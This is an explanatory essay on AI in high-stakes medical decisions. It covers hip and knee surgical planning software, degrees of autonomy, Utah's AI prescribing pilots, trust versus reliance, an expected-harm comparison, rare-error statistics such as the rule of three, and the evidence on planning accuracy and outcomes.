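# Trusting AI with High-Stakes Medical Decisions: Surgical Planning, Oversight and Liability

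## Planning an operation and what AI does in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in surgical planning is the use of software, most of it trained on data from earlier patients, to work out how an operation should go before it starts. It is one of several kinds of medical AI that can determine what happens to a patient, such as which implant goes in, where a robot cuts, or whether someone gets another three months of a drug. A program can now produce a complete plan for a hip replacement in about five minutes. In other parts of medicine, a few systems are allowed to act without a clinician approving each case. Whether doctors and hospitals should hand over such decisions, and who is responsible for the result if they do, depends heavily on what the systems do, which is often less and occasionally more than the word "AI" suggests.

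### What a surgical plan decides

A surgical plan is the set of decisions a surgeon and patient make before an operation: whether to operate, which route to take, which implant to use and how to position it. Hip replacement, or total hip arthroplasty, involves all of these decisions. The hip is a ball-and-socket joint. The surgeon removes the worn head of the thigh bone (the femur), sets an artificial cup into the socket of the pelvis, and fixes a stem with a new ball into the hollow of the femur.

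Whether to operate at all is the largest and least technical of these decisions. It depends on pain, what the patient can still do, other illnesses and how much risk the patient will accept. The next decision is the route to the hip. A posterolateral approach enters from behind and gives the surgeon a good view, but requires cutting through part of the muscles that rotate the hip. A direct anterior approach avoids this by passing between muscles at the front, but leaves less room to work on the femur. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted direct anterior approach versus posterolateral approach in total hip arthroplasty*, studied 287 patients who were suitable for either route. The surgical team explained both and let the patients choose; 206 chose the anterior route and 81 the posterolateral one.

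The plan then sets numerical values for the size of the cup and stem, the height of the cut through the femur, the length of the leg after surgery, and two angles for the cup. Inclination, which some surgeons call abduction, is how steeply the cup's opening tilts, and anteversion is how far the opening faces forwards. A wrong angle or size can let the ball slip out of the cup, or make the implant loosen or wear early, and the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence-driven preoperative CT 3D planning* links such errors to a higher chance of repeat surgery.

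AI planning software deals with sizes, angles and cuts. Researchers have also built models that predict who is a suitable candidate for a joint replacement. But in *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, Glinkowski, Spalińska and colleagues (2026) found that developers had tested most predictive models only on patients from a single centre, and that almost nobody had studied what happens when clinicians use one. They rank the planning of joint replacements among the most mature uses of AI in orthopaedics. So an "AI plan" for a hip usually means the geometry of an operation that the patient and surgeon have already agreed on.

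### From the scan to the operating table

In older planning, the surgeon lays outlines of implants over a flat X-ray and looks for the best fit. The 2026 meta-analysis *Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty* found that this method predicts implant size less accurately than three-dimensional planning does. An AI plan starts from a computed tomography (CT) scan, a stack of X-ray slices that a computer assembles into a three-dimensional image. For the planning system AI-HIP, Zheng and colleagues took low-dose scans of the hip and knee on the side of the operation, in slices one millimetre thick. The scan must include the knee because surgeons measure the twist of the upper femur relative to the bone's lower end.

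The software then outlines the bones, a step called segmentation. The scan is a grid of grey values, and the software has to label each point as pelvis, femur or neither before it can build a model of either bone. People used to do this by hand, slice by slice. Now a neural network, a program that has learned the task from examples, does it.

To measure tilt, length and rotation on a bone model, the software needs landmarks, which are fixed points on the skeleton. Products differ in how much of this process they automate. *A study on the feasibility and initial outcomes*, a report on the use of AI-HIP in repeat hip surgery, describes how the product combines hand-labelled landmarks with an automatic search for the best-fitting implant. A misplaced landmark shifts every measurement that depends on it, even if the outline of the bone is perfect.

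The next step is to choose the implant and its position. In the protocol that Zheng and colleagues followed, the cup is set at 40° of inclination and 20° of anteversion for every patient. These target angles come from a convention, while finding the bone and fitting the implant to it are specific to each patient. The software then predicts the angle of the stem, helps select the ball, and simulates the saw cut to show how much of the femur to keep and how deep the stem should sit.

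Then the surgeon approves or changes the plan. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 95 hip replacements at one Chinese hospital, all in joints damaged by a developmental disorder or an old infection, and all planned with a product named AIJOINT. One senior surgeon reviewed the bone outlines and the plan for each hip and could have altered any of them, but altered none. The outputs may have been good, or the review may have been light; the study could not show which.

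The same surgeon could depart from the plan during the operation if the bone was weak or the soft tissue too tight, and often did. The implanted cup was exactly the planned size in only about 60 to 65% of hips, so even plans that nobody had edited on the screen changed during surgery in more than a third of cases. Cup angles also differed from the plan. Zheng and colleagues aimed for an anteversion of 20° and measured the result on a second CT scan. The averages were close to the target, at 21° by the anterior route and 24° by the posterolateral one, but individual cups varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 8° in both groups.

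Sometimes a plan is useful because it shows that the ordinary operation will not work. In Lu and colleagues' study, the smallest available stem was too big for a 70-year-old woman's femur in the model. The surgeon prepared to cut and reconstruct the bone, which proved necessary during the operation.

### Four kinds of system

AIJOINT and AI-HIP are planning software that take one type of scan and return one type of plan. According to a summary of its regulatory record published by the firm Innolitics, a third product, Formus Hip, builds its bone models without user input and fits both stem and cup, and the surgeon then adjusts the result on screen. Regulators have let such products onto the market as aids. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared AIJOINT to "assist surgeons with preoperative planning" of hip and knee replacements, and its record, in a passage Innolitics reproduces,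 includes a warning that its output "cannot be used as a basis for clinical diagnosis and treatment decisions alone".

Live guidance helps the surgeon during the operation. A product can combine it with planning, as OTS Hip does. Another record on the Innolitics site describes OTS Hip as pairing a planning program with one that gives the surgeon real-time navigation. Some live guidance involves no plan. An article on the legal news site Mondaq describes the removal of a brain tumour in which AI analysed the surgical video live and helped the team identify important structures, while the surgeon remained responsible. Live guidance leaves far less time for checking than a plan that arrives the day before. It can also go wrong in use. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, cites the recall of a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery, where it is unclear who should bear the blame.

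Robots are the kind most easily misunderstood, because most of them make no decisions. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorted 49 robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 on a five-level scale. Forty-two were at the lowest level, under the surgeon's continuous control. The best-known of these is the da Vinci, which the surgeon steers through every movement from a console. Four could carry out a preprogrammed task, three could also generate a strategy for the individual patient, and none reached the top two levels. One of the three that could generate a strategy, the TSolution One, comes with software that designs a plan for the patient's anatomy. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

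General language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text in reply to whatever a user types, so a surgeon or a patient can ask one whether to operate, by which route and with what implant. Unlike the other three kinds of AI, they can address every planning decision on the list but were not built for any of them. Glinkowski and colleagues report that such models can draft discharge summaries and operative reports faster than clinicians, but that invented content still limits their use in clinics. Their literature search ended in December 2025, so it does not cover models released since. The law may also treat a chatbot differently from planning software that gives the same answer. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that whether medical device rules apply can depend on a tool's functions and its intended use, the purpose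 for which its maker offers it.

### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

Published scales of autonomy conflict. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling TSolution One at level 3. The 2026 review *Surgery 4.0* classes robotic bone milling as level 4 on a six-level scale, along with lasers that reshape the cornea, although in both cases a surgeon sets or validates the plan and supervises the machine. For questions of trust and responsibility, it is simpler to ask what a clinician must do before the system's output reaches the patient.

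A system *advises* if it only provides information and a clinician carries out any resulting action. It *acts after approval* if it carries out a step itself, such as cutting bone or sending a prescription, once a clinician has approved that step for that patient. It *acts alone*, or is autonomous, if it acts on a case without a clinician approving that case first. A system that prescribes drugs this way is still autonomous if a doctor reviews its cases a week later, because the review may catch a pattern of errors but the first patients will already have the drug.

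| System | What it does | What a clinician does first | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIJOINT, AI-HIP, Formus Hip | Proposes implant size and position | Reviews the plan and performs the operation | Advises |
| OTS Hip (guidance program) | Gives navigation during surgery | Performs the operation | Advises |
| TSolution One | Mills bone according to a plan | Approves the plan, then supervises | Acts after approval |
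| Doctronic (August 2026) | Processes repeat prescriptions | Authorises each one | Acts after approval |
| Nolla Health (November 2026) | Selects acne drugs from photographs and medical history | Reviews each prescription | Acts after approval |
| IDx-DR | Screens eye photographs for diabetic damage | Nothing at the point of care | Acts alone |

The da Vinci robot is not in the table because it only transmits the surgeon's movements. The table does include IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it interprets images without a physician's review at the point of care, though its task is to find patients who need a specialist, not to give a final diagnosis.

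The two prescribing services are changing. Both operate in Utah, where the state can suspend some of its rules for companies that test AI. Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In the spring of 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* still required a licensed practitioner to authorise every request, and in August Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that doctors were still doing so. News coverage has nonetheless tended to describe Doctronic as a machine that prescribes by itself, and AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

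Nolla Health goes further, since its system can start a patient on a drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician must check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they reach a pharmacy. The system then prescribes directly to another 400 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a physician checks a monthly sample of at least 10%. The state must approve each reduction in oversight, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes. In November 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage, with two physicians reviewing every prescription, according to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* When the second stage begins, the same software, with the same error rate, will prescribe without a physician's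 prior review.

These degrees describe what a system has permission to do, while delegation, which means letting a system's output settle a decision, depends on how people use that output. AIJOINT only advises, but a surgeon who approves every plan without a real check has still delegated the plan. The surgeon in Lu and colleagues' study seems to have partly delegated, accepting all the plans on paper and then overruling many of the cup sizes with the bone in view.

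### A hip that dislocates

In a made-up but ordinary case, a hospital buys planning software for hip replacements. For one patient, the software proposes a size and angle for the cup. The surgeon looks at the plan, finds nothing wrong, approves it and places the cup accordingly. Some months later, the patient bends to pick something up and the hip dislocates. It dislocates again, and the patient needs a second operation to reposition the cup.

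Nobody in this case has obviously done anything wrong, and the cause of the dislocation is unknown. The software may have misplaced a landmark on the pelvis, so the angle on the screen was wrong. The plan may have been sound but the cup went in several degrees off, which the scatter in Zheng and colleagues' measurements makes quite possible. Or the cup may be where any good surgeon would have put it, and the hip dislocated anyway.

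Six parties have a stake in which of these is true. The patient bears the injury and the second operation. The surgeon approved the plan and carried it out. The hospital chose the software and decided how its staff would use it, while the developer built it and sold it under its own name. Insurers pay for the second operation and for any claim against the surgeon, the hospital or the developer. The regulator allowed the product to be sold or the practitioner to practise. In the United States, the FDA oversees devices and the states oversee the people who practise medicine, a division that AP identifies as a source of the trouble over Doctronic.

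Four legal ideas connect these parties. Device approval is a regulator's permission to sell a product for a stated medical use. A licence is legal permission to practise within a defined scope, which the granting authority can limit or withdraw. Negligence is harm caused by falling short of the standard of care, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances. Product liability is the duty of a maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a defective product. If the software misplaced a landmark, the patient with the dislocated hip may have a product liability claim against the developer, and perhaps also a negligence claim against a surgeon who should have noticed the error. If the plan was good but the surgeon did not place the cup where it specified, only negligence is in question. If the cup is where it should be, the patient may have no claim against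 anyone.

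## What would justify trusting an AI system with a medical decision

The patient whose hip dislocated may never have heard of the planning software. The patient trusted the surgeon, who relied on the program. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could trust the program itself, and the answer affects what a hospital should ask for before it lets a system's output settle a decision.

### Trust and reliance

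Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, uses two cases to distinguish trust from reliance. A thief who has watched a homeowner leave the house at nine every Monday plans a burglary around her habit. A man with a chronic illness goes to his doctor of 15 years, confident that she will find some way to ease his pain. Both men depend on what someone else will do, but it would be odd to say that the thief trusts the homeowner. He predicts what she will do but has no belief about her motives towards him, and the accounts of trust that Hatherley draws on require such a belief. For the philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones, to trust people is to count on their goodwill. For Russell Hardin, it is to believe that they treat your interests as part of their own.

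Being trusted also brings responsibility. Patients can blame a doctor who ignores their pain, but when a program misses a fatal disease, people blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Since a program has no motives and cannot bear blame, Hatherley concludes that patients can rely on it but cannot trust it.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing the disappointment people feel when a lift breaks with the betrayal they feel when a friend gives away a secret. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the fear lasts, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him. Ryan accepts that AI fits what he calls the rational account of trust, which treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, but argues that this account describes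 reliance, not trust. He also objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which an expert group of the European Commission had adopted, because it shifts responsibility from the people who make and use a system to the system itself.

Kelp and Simion (2024) argue in *Trustworthy AI* that trustworthiness is a matter of obligations and does not require goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises their view as holding that an artefact's obligations come from its function, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. A planning program with a strong disposition to do both would count as trustworthy, and goodwill would only add to that.

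Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies more bluntly to Hatherley that it doesn't matter if a medical algorithm cannot be trustworthy, because people mostly want it to be accurate and consistent. The paper compares complaining about its lack of trustworthiness to complaining that a vintage sports car does not love its owner back. Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations by itself, arguing that what a clinician owes a patient depends on the facts of the situation, whatever the patient's attitude.

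For a surgeon choosing software, Mainz seems right. The surgeon needs to know how often the plans are wrong and how badly, and the program's lack of goodwill changes neither figure. The patient does lose something if nobody is accountable for the decision, but the remedy is to keep a person or an organisation accountable. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) argues for this. It says that asking the public to trust AI means asking people to make themselves vulnerable to companies that have given them little reason to do so, and it argues instead for reliance backed by enforceable law.

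Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "trust". *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, the work of an international panel, defines trust in a medical AI as giving it discretionary power over a specific task, which is close to what delegation means here, and holds that only warranted trust should be promoted. Evidence has to justify giving an AI that power, whether that is called trust or delegation.

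### When reliance is warranted

*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes appropriate reliance as confidence that matches a system's actual reliability. Clinicians with too much confidence accept the system's errors, and those with too little reject good advice. To calibrate their confidence, they need measured performance on patients like their own, knowledge of the system's limits, an indication of when its output is uncertain, and a remedy when it fails.

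Performance figures for medical AI often come from patients who differ from those the system would treat. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) discuss an evaluation of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covers only cases in which the system's confidence cleared a threshold set in advance, and agreement was 87.0% in cases below it. The researchers also included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so a clinic that used the system for all its patients could not expect 96.3% agreement.

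How information reaches the system matters as much as who the patient is. In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, which Sivanathan and colleagues also cite, three language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers typed in the case. When participants described the problem in their own words, the figure dropped below 34.5%. Those models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out a history, but testing them on tidy written cases would not show whether they are.

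A performance figure that might otherwise mislead can be useful if users know the limits within which it applies. If a clinic uses the researchers' confidence threshold, takes the same sort of patient and sends everyone else to a doctor, 96.3% is a fair guide to the system's performance on the cases it handles. For a hip planner, the relevant limits would include the deformities, old implants and scan types its developer had tested it on.

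The threshold only works if the system's confidence falls when it is more likely to be wrong, and language models have been poor at this. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut the patient's history from complete to 20% complete. The models indicated that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases with the full history and in only 13.8% with most of it missing. They did not widen their list of possible diagnoses either. A surgical planning program should likewise signal uncertainty when a landmark is hard to find. If every plan looks equally precise, the surgeon cannot tell which ones need a second look.

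Every system will sometimes fail, however well it meets these conditions, so they should include a remedy. Kerasidou and colleagues want clear routes to accountability and redress in place before the public has to depend on the technology. A remedy does not make the next plan correct, but it makes someone other than the patient bear part of the loss when a plan is wrong, which gives them a reason to prevent errors.

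### The expected-harm test

These conditions say what a hospital must know. Whether it should then delegate depends on a comparison: it should do so when the system's error rates, weighted by severity, plus any harms that it newly creates, come to less than the weighted errors of the clinician whom it replaces. In symbols, for each type of error *i*, let *a* be the system's rate, *c* the clinician's rate and *s* the severity, and let *N* stand for the new harms. The test is then

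$$\sum_i a_i s_i + N < \sum_i c_i s_i$$

Patient-safety researchers have long worked on *s*. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists scales from the World Health Organization and a US federal agency that both run from no harm to death. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used the World Health Organization's definitions to evaluate language models' advice. They took 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. They gave more weight to errors that could do more harm, and they counted failing to recommend a necessary action as an error.

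Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a test that looked only for bad recommendations would have missed most of them. Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A patient with no access to a specialist may face something like that alternative, so a system that would be a poor substitute for a specialist could still be safer than what that patient would otherwise have.

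Accuracy alone cannot replace this calculation. In a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, a language model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters contained an actively harmful recommendation. Follow-up found no patient harmed by these recommendations, which is reassuring but also shows that a rating of potential harm does not measure actual injury.

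Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let software finalize its hip surgery plans. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Errors per 10,000 plans (invented figures) | Severity weight | Surgeon | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: wrong size, put right during surgery | 1 | 300 | 150 |
| Moderate: lasting difference in leg length | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Severe: repeat operation | 100 | 20 | 18 |
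| New and severe: a mistake no surgeon would make | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| **Weighted harm** | | **2,900** | **2,650** |

The software makes 44% fewer errors but causes only 9% less harm, because most of the errors it avoids are minor. It narrowly passes the test. If it made six of the new errors instead of three, its total would be 2,950 and it would fail. That failure depends on using a severity weight of 100, and the software would pass at any weight below 87.5. Data on error rates can't show which weight is right. A patient who dreads a second operation may choose a different weight from one who mainly wants legs of equal length.

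The surgeon's column should show the results of a particular surgeon or team. A specialist who replaces hips every day will have lower numbers than a colleague who does a few a year, so the same product can pass in one hospital and fail in another. The software's column should describe the arrangement the hospital will actually use, accounting for any errors a reviewing surgeon would catch. It should also include new harms that occur even when the plan is perfect, such as the extra radiation every patient receives from a CT scan compared with a flat X-ray.

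### How many clean cases a safety claim needs

In the invented example, the verdict depended on three extra errors in 10,000 plans. A trial of 250 plans would most likely contain none of these errors, whether the true rate was three or six in 10,000. Rare and severe failures strongly affect the result of the test and are the hardest to measure.

Surgeons faced this problem long before AI. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had begun to report keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley had set out in 1983. Under this rule, if none of *n* patients had a given adverse event, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*.

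If each case has a chance *p* of a serious error, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since a higher rate would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 cases the bound is close to 3/*n*.

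If an AI system handles 250 cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. In a hospital that replaces 500 hips a year, that would be six serious errors annually. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error. These figures are the worst case compatible with the data. The real rate may be far lower, but a small study cannot show that it is. Eypasch and colleagues applied the same calculation to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

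AI evaluations of similar size have the same weakness. Even with no serious errors, a study of 95 hips, like that of Lu and colleagues, could not bring the upper bound on the serious error rate below about 3%, and neither could the first stage of Nolla Health's prescribing pilot, with 100 patients. A single serious error would raise the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, so a developer would need about 47,000 cases, rather than 30,000, to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

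A safety record should count as clean only if someone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients it covered and for how long. The length of follow-up matters because a hip can dislocate months after an operation that looked successful at discharge.

Developers can also fool themselves by checking the results as they come in and stopping when the numbers look good. The 95% in the rule of three holds only if they fix the number of cases beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that stays valid however often the developer looks and whenever testing stops. A developer can repair each failure that testing reveals, so this bound covers a slightly different risk, the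 chance that the next case brings a kind of failure nobody has seen.

The classic Good–Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next case will show a new type of failure by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 1,000 test plans turned up eight types of failure once each, the chance that the next plan would show a new type is about 0.8%. The reasoning is that many types seen only once suggest many others that haven't appeared yet. Li and colleagues use this idea to derive an upper bound on the chance, with a guarantee, but their basic version assumes that test cases are drawn independently from the same population as the patients who will later depend on the system.

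### What an update or a new patient does to the evidence

That assumption fails whenever the program or the patients change. Suppose a developer has 30,000 clean plans from one version and then retrains the network that outlines the bones. The new version may be better on average and still fail on hips that the old one handled well. The 30,000 plans remain evidence about the old program, but they are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave similarly.

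*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's own report on an AI agent that talks with patients, describes a safety evaluation with a sample of 306,965. A single series of that length without failures would support an upper bound on the failure rate near 1 in 100,000. But the evaluation covered successive versions of the system, which improved along the way, so no single version was tested on the whole sample.

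A developer of planning software can recover some of the lost evidence with little effort by running stored scans through the new version and comparing the plans. The old record still applies where the plans are identical. Where they differ, someone has to find out which is better, and the patient's actual result is only a partial guide because it followed from the old plan. This comparison is harder for a chatbot, since a new version may ask different questions and so get a different history from the patient.

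Test results are weaker evidence when a system is used on different patients, even if its code has not changed. A group that makes up 5% of a 30,000-case test contributes 1,500 cases. If the system makes no errors on those cases, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is 1 in 500, twenty times higher than the bound for the full test. Doctors cannot always tell which differences between patients will affect the system. Wu and colleagues had specialists change their cases in ways that should not alter the right advice, such as adding an item of medical history, and every model did worse on the altered versions. Li and colleagues offer a correction for known differences between the test cases and the eventual patients, but it cannot correct for differences that nobody has thought of.

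### One fault, many patients

An average error rate does not measure whether errors happen separately or together. QRISK2, a risk formula rather than a neural network, provides an example from British general practice. It estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and doctors use it in deciding whom to offer drugs such as statins. In April 2016, the company TPP found that the QRISK2 calculator built into SystmOne, its patient record system, was misreading some codes carried over from patients' records. According to an NHS letter published by Pulse, scores since 2009 may have been wrong, although doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got correct scores.

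TPP estimated that the QRisk2 fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices (Digital Health, *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*). The UK regulator, the MHRA, said the fault could have made scores too high or too low and that the overall risk to these patients was low. A practice with 100 wrong scores over several years, some too high and some too low, would have had little chance of noticing a pattern.

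Two hypothetical ways of treating 10,000 patients can have the same average error rate of 1% but very different worst cases. If many surgeons make their mistakes independently, the number of patients affected will almost always fall between 70 and 130. If everyone instead depends on one program with a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault that spoils every plan, the average is still 100 patients, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. Most trials of the second arrangement would find no errors. The rule of three gives no protection here, because it assumes independent cases, and 30,000 plans that share one hidden fault are closer to a single case in that respect.

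Each error does more damage when many happen together. A hospital can fit 100 repeat operations into its year, but 10,000 would leave patients waiting in pain and crowd out other patients. The expected-harm test should count this extra damage as a newly created harm, because otherwise it would score the two arrangements equally.

Whether shared systems are worse overall is debatable. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have exaggerated the problem. Writing mainly about hiring, they point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This argument applies poorly to medicine, where missing one patient's tumour does not help another patient get a correct diagnosis, and where a second opinion is worth little if the second hospital runs the same program.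 Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm loses the benefit of diverse judgments, but note that it may make faults easier to find and remove. QRISK2 partly supports this. Once TPP had found the error, it could correct the calculator for every practice, but finding it may have taken seven years.

Using different systems to check each other can restore some independence. When Wu and colleagues had language models review one another's advice, teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, which suggests that different companies' models share only some of their errors. A hospital might therefore use one company's system to check another's hip surgery plans. It would first need to know what the two products have in common, because models that share a foundation or training data can fail the same people, according to earlier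 research cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

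## The case for delegating: accuracy, outcomes and access

A hospital that knows how often a system fails still needs a reason to hand a decision to it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. AI systems plan at least as accurately as specialists.
2. More accurate plans give patients better results.
3. The benefit is larger than any risk the systems add.
4. Refusing to delegate also harms patients, because specialists are scarce and make mistakes.

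The premise about risk restates the expected-harm test. The premise about better results is the only one a hospital could drop. If software plans as well as a specialist and patients do equally well, delegating may still be worthwhile, because the specialist can spend the time on another patient. Equal results are enough only if the system saves time or money.

### Accuracy against the surgeon's own choice

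Most of the evidence on AI planning comes from hip replacement. *Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty* covers 15 studies with 1,889 patients. All 15 took place in China, and 13 used the same product, AI-HIP. The studies usually tested whether the planned implant size matched the size the surgeon used. AI plans predicted the exact size used more often than templates on flat X-rays did, with odds ratios of 3.96 for the cup and 3.27 for the stem.

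An odds ratio of 4 means that the odds are four times as high, not the accuracy. In the largest of the studies, *Clinical application of artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional planning* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023), with 220 patients in each group, the planned cup size was exactly right in 77% of hips with AI and 40% with templates. The odds of a match were therefore about 3.3 to 1 with AI and 0.7 to 1 with templates. This gives an odds ratio of nearly 5, although AI was right less than twice as often.

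Two other meta-analyses reached similar figures. Altahtamouni, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning*, found odds ratios of 3.85 for the cup and 3.28 for the stem. Al-Zubaidi, Alzuabidi and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of AI-Assisted Methods in Preoperative Templating*, found 4.16 and 3.67. This agreement is weaker confirmation than separate studies would provide, because every study in those two reviews is also among the 15.

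The reviews also differ in how they report the studies they pool. *Value of 3D preoperative planning for primary total hip arthroplasty* (Huo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) appears as a randomised trial in one review, a prospective cohort in another and a cross-sectional study in the third. For a different study, one review counts 12 exact cup matches in 60 hips planned with templates, and another counts 20. Yang and colleagues describe their study as both retrospective and randomised, and list a medical technology company among their affiliations.

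Across studies, AI plans gave the exact cup size in 54% to 91% of hips, and templates did so in 15% to 72%, so templates in one hospital did better than AI in another. The highest figures for both methods come from the same hospital, where every patient had the same disease. This suggests that the patients and the surgeons matter as much as the software.

An average can also hide large errors. In a study of severely dislocated hips, AI predicted the exact cup size in 59% of cases and templates did so in 30%, but AI was off by more than one size in 9 of 49 hips, compared with 3 of 43 for templates. A small study of hips with a developmental deformity found the same pattern, though a larger one did not. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they show why a hospital should ask how far off the wrong plans were, as well as how many were right.

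The results above don't compare AI with a specialist who works from the same CT scan. The same meta-analysis found an odds ratio of 5.32 for predicting the exact cup size when surgeons or engineers planned in three dimensions without AI, compared with flat templates. That is higher than the odds ratio for AI, but much less certain. Huo and colleagues planned the same 59 hips in all three ways. The cup size was exactly right in 75% of AI plans, 71% of human three-dimensional plans and 41% of template plans. For the stem, the figures were 71% for AI and 76% for human three-dimensional planning. Al-Zubaidi and colleagues report that neither difference between AI and human three-dimensional planning was significant, and that AI was 28 minutes faster. The claim that AI plans as well as a specialist with the same information therefore rests largely on these 59 hips.

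Using the implanted size as the right answer can also skew the match rate. A surgeon who has seen the plan may try the planned size first and keep it if it fits reasonably well, which raises the match rate. If the surgeon overrules a correct plan, the study counts an error against the software. A match rate can therefore show that software agrees with surgeons, but not that it is better than they are.

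### From implant fit to pain and walking

Implant fit is a surrogate measure, meaning that it stands in for outcomes that matter to patients. The 2026 meta-analysis also pooled outcomes closer to the patient, which showed modest improvements. The Harris Hip Score, a 100-point scale of pain and function, was 0.73 points higher after AI planning. Patients need an improvement of about 16 to 18 points to notice a benefit, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out any one of certain studies. Leg lengths were 1.6 millimetres closer to equal, blood loss was 36 millilitres lower and operations were about 16 minutes shorter. Al-Zubaidi and colleagues, who included fewer studies, found that operations were 9 minutes shorter, or 4 minutes shorter when they removed Yang and colleagues' data.

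*Advantages and effectiveness of AI three-dimensional reconstruction technology in the preoperative planning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares 109 past hip replacements at one Chinese hospital, 55 planned with AI and 54 with templates. The average Harris hip score was 89 in the AI group and 85 in the template group six months after surgery, and 95 and 94 at 12 months. The AI group may have recovered faster, with little difference between the groups by 12 months. But patients were not randomly assigned to a planning method, so the early gap could also reflect differences between the patients in each group.

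The knee studies are smaller. Min, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of traditional template measurements and artificial intelligence preoperative planning*, did randomise their 48 patients, 24 to each method. One surgeon performed every operation and knew the predicted sizes. Patients in the AI group had less pain for two weeks, by less than one point on a 10-point scale, but the difference was gone by one month. Their knee function scores were about five points higher at three months, when scoring ended.

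*Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 patients whose knee surgery was planned with AI with 11 whose surgery was not. The surgeon recommended AI planning for the more deformed knees, so the groups differed from the start. After six months, the AI group scored 15 on a 100-point symptom scale, where lower is better, and the other group scored 17. Overall leg alignment was no better in the AI group. That group also had cutting guides printed to fit their bones, so the study could not separate the effect of the planning from that of the guides.

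Good implant positioning does not guarantee a good result. In *A study on the feasibility and initial outcomes*, surgeons used AI-HIP to plan repeat surgery on 39 hips. Every implant was within the accepted safe range of angles, but three hips dislocated within two months. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether three dislocations is high or low for such difficult operations.

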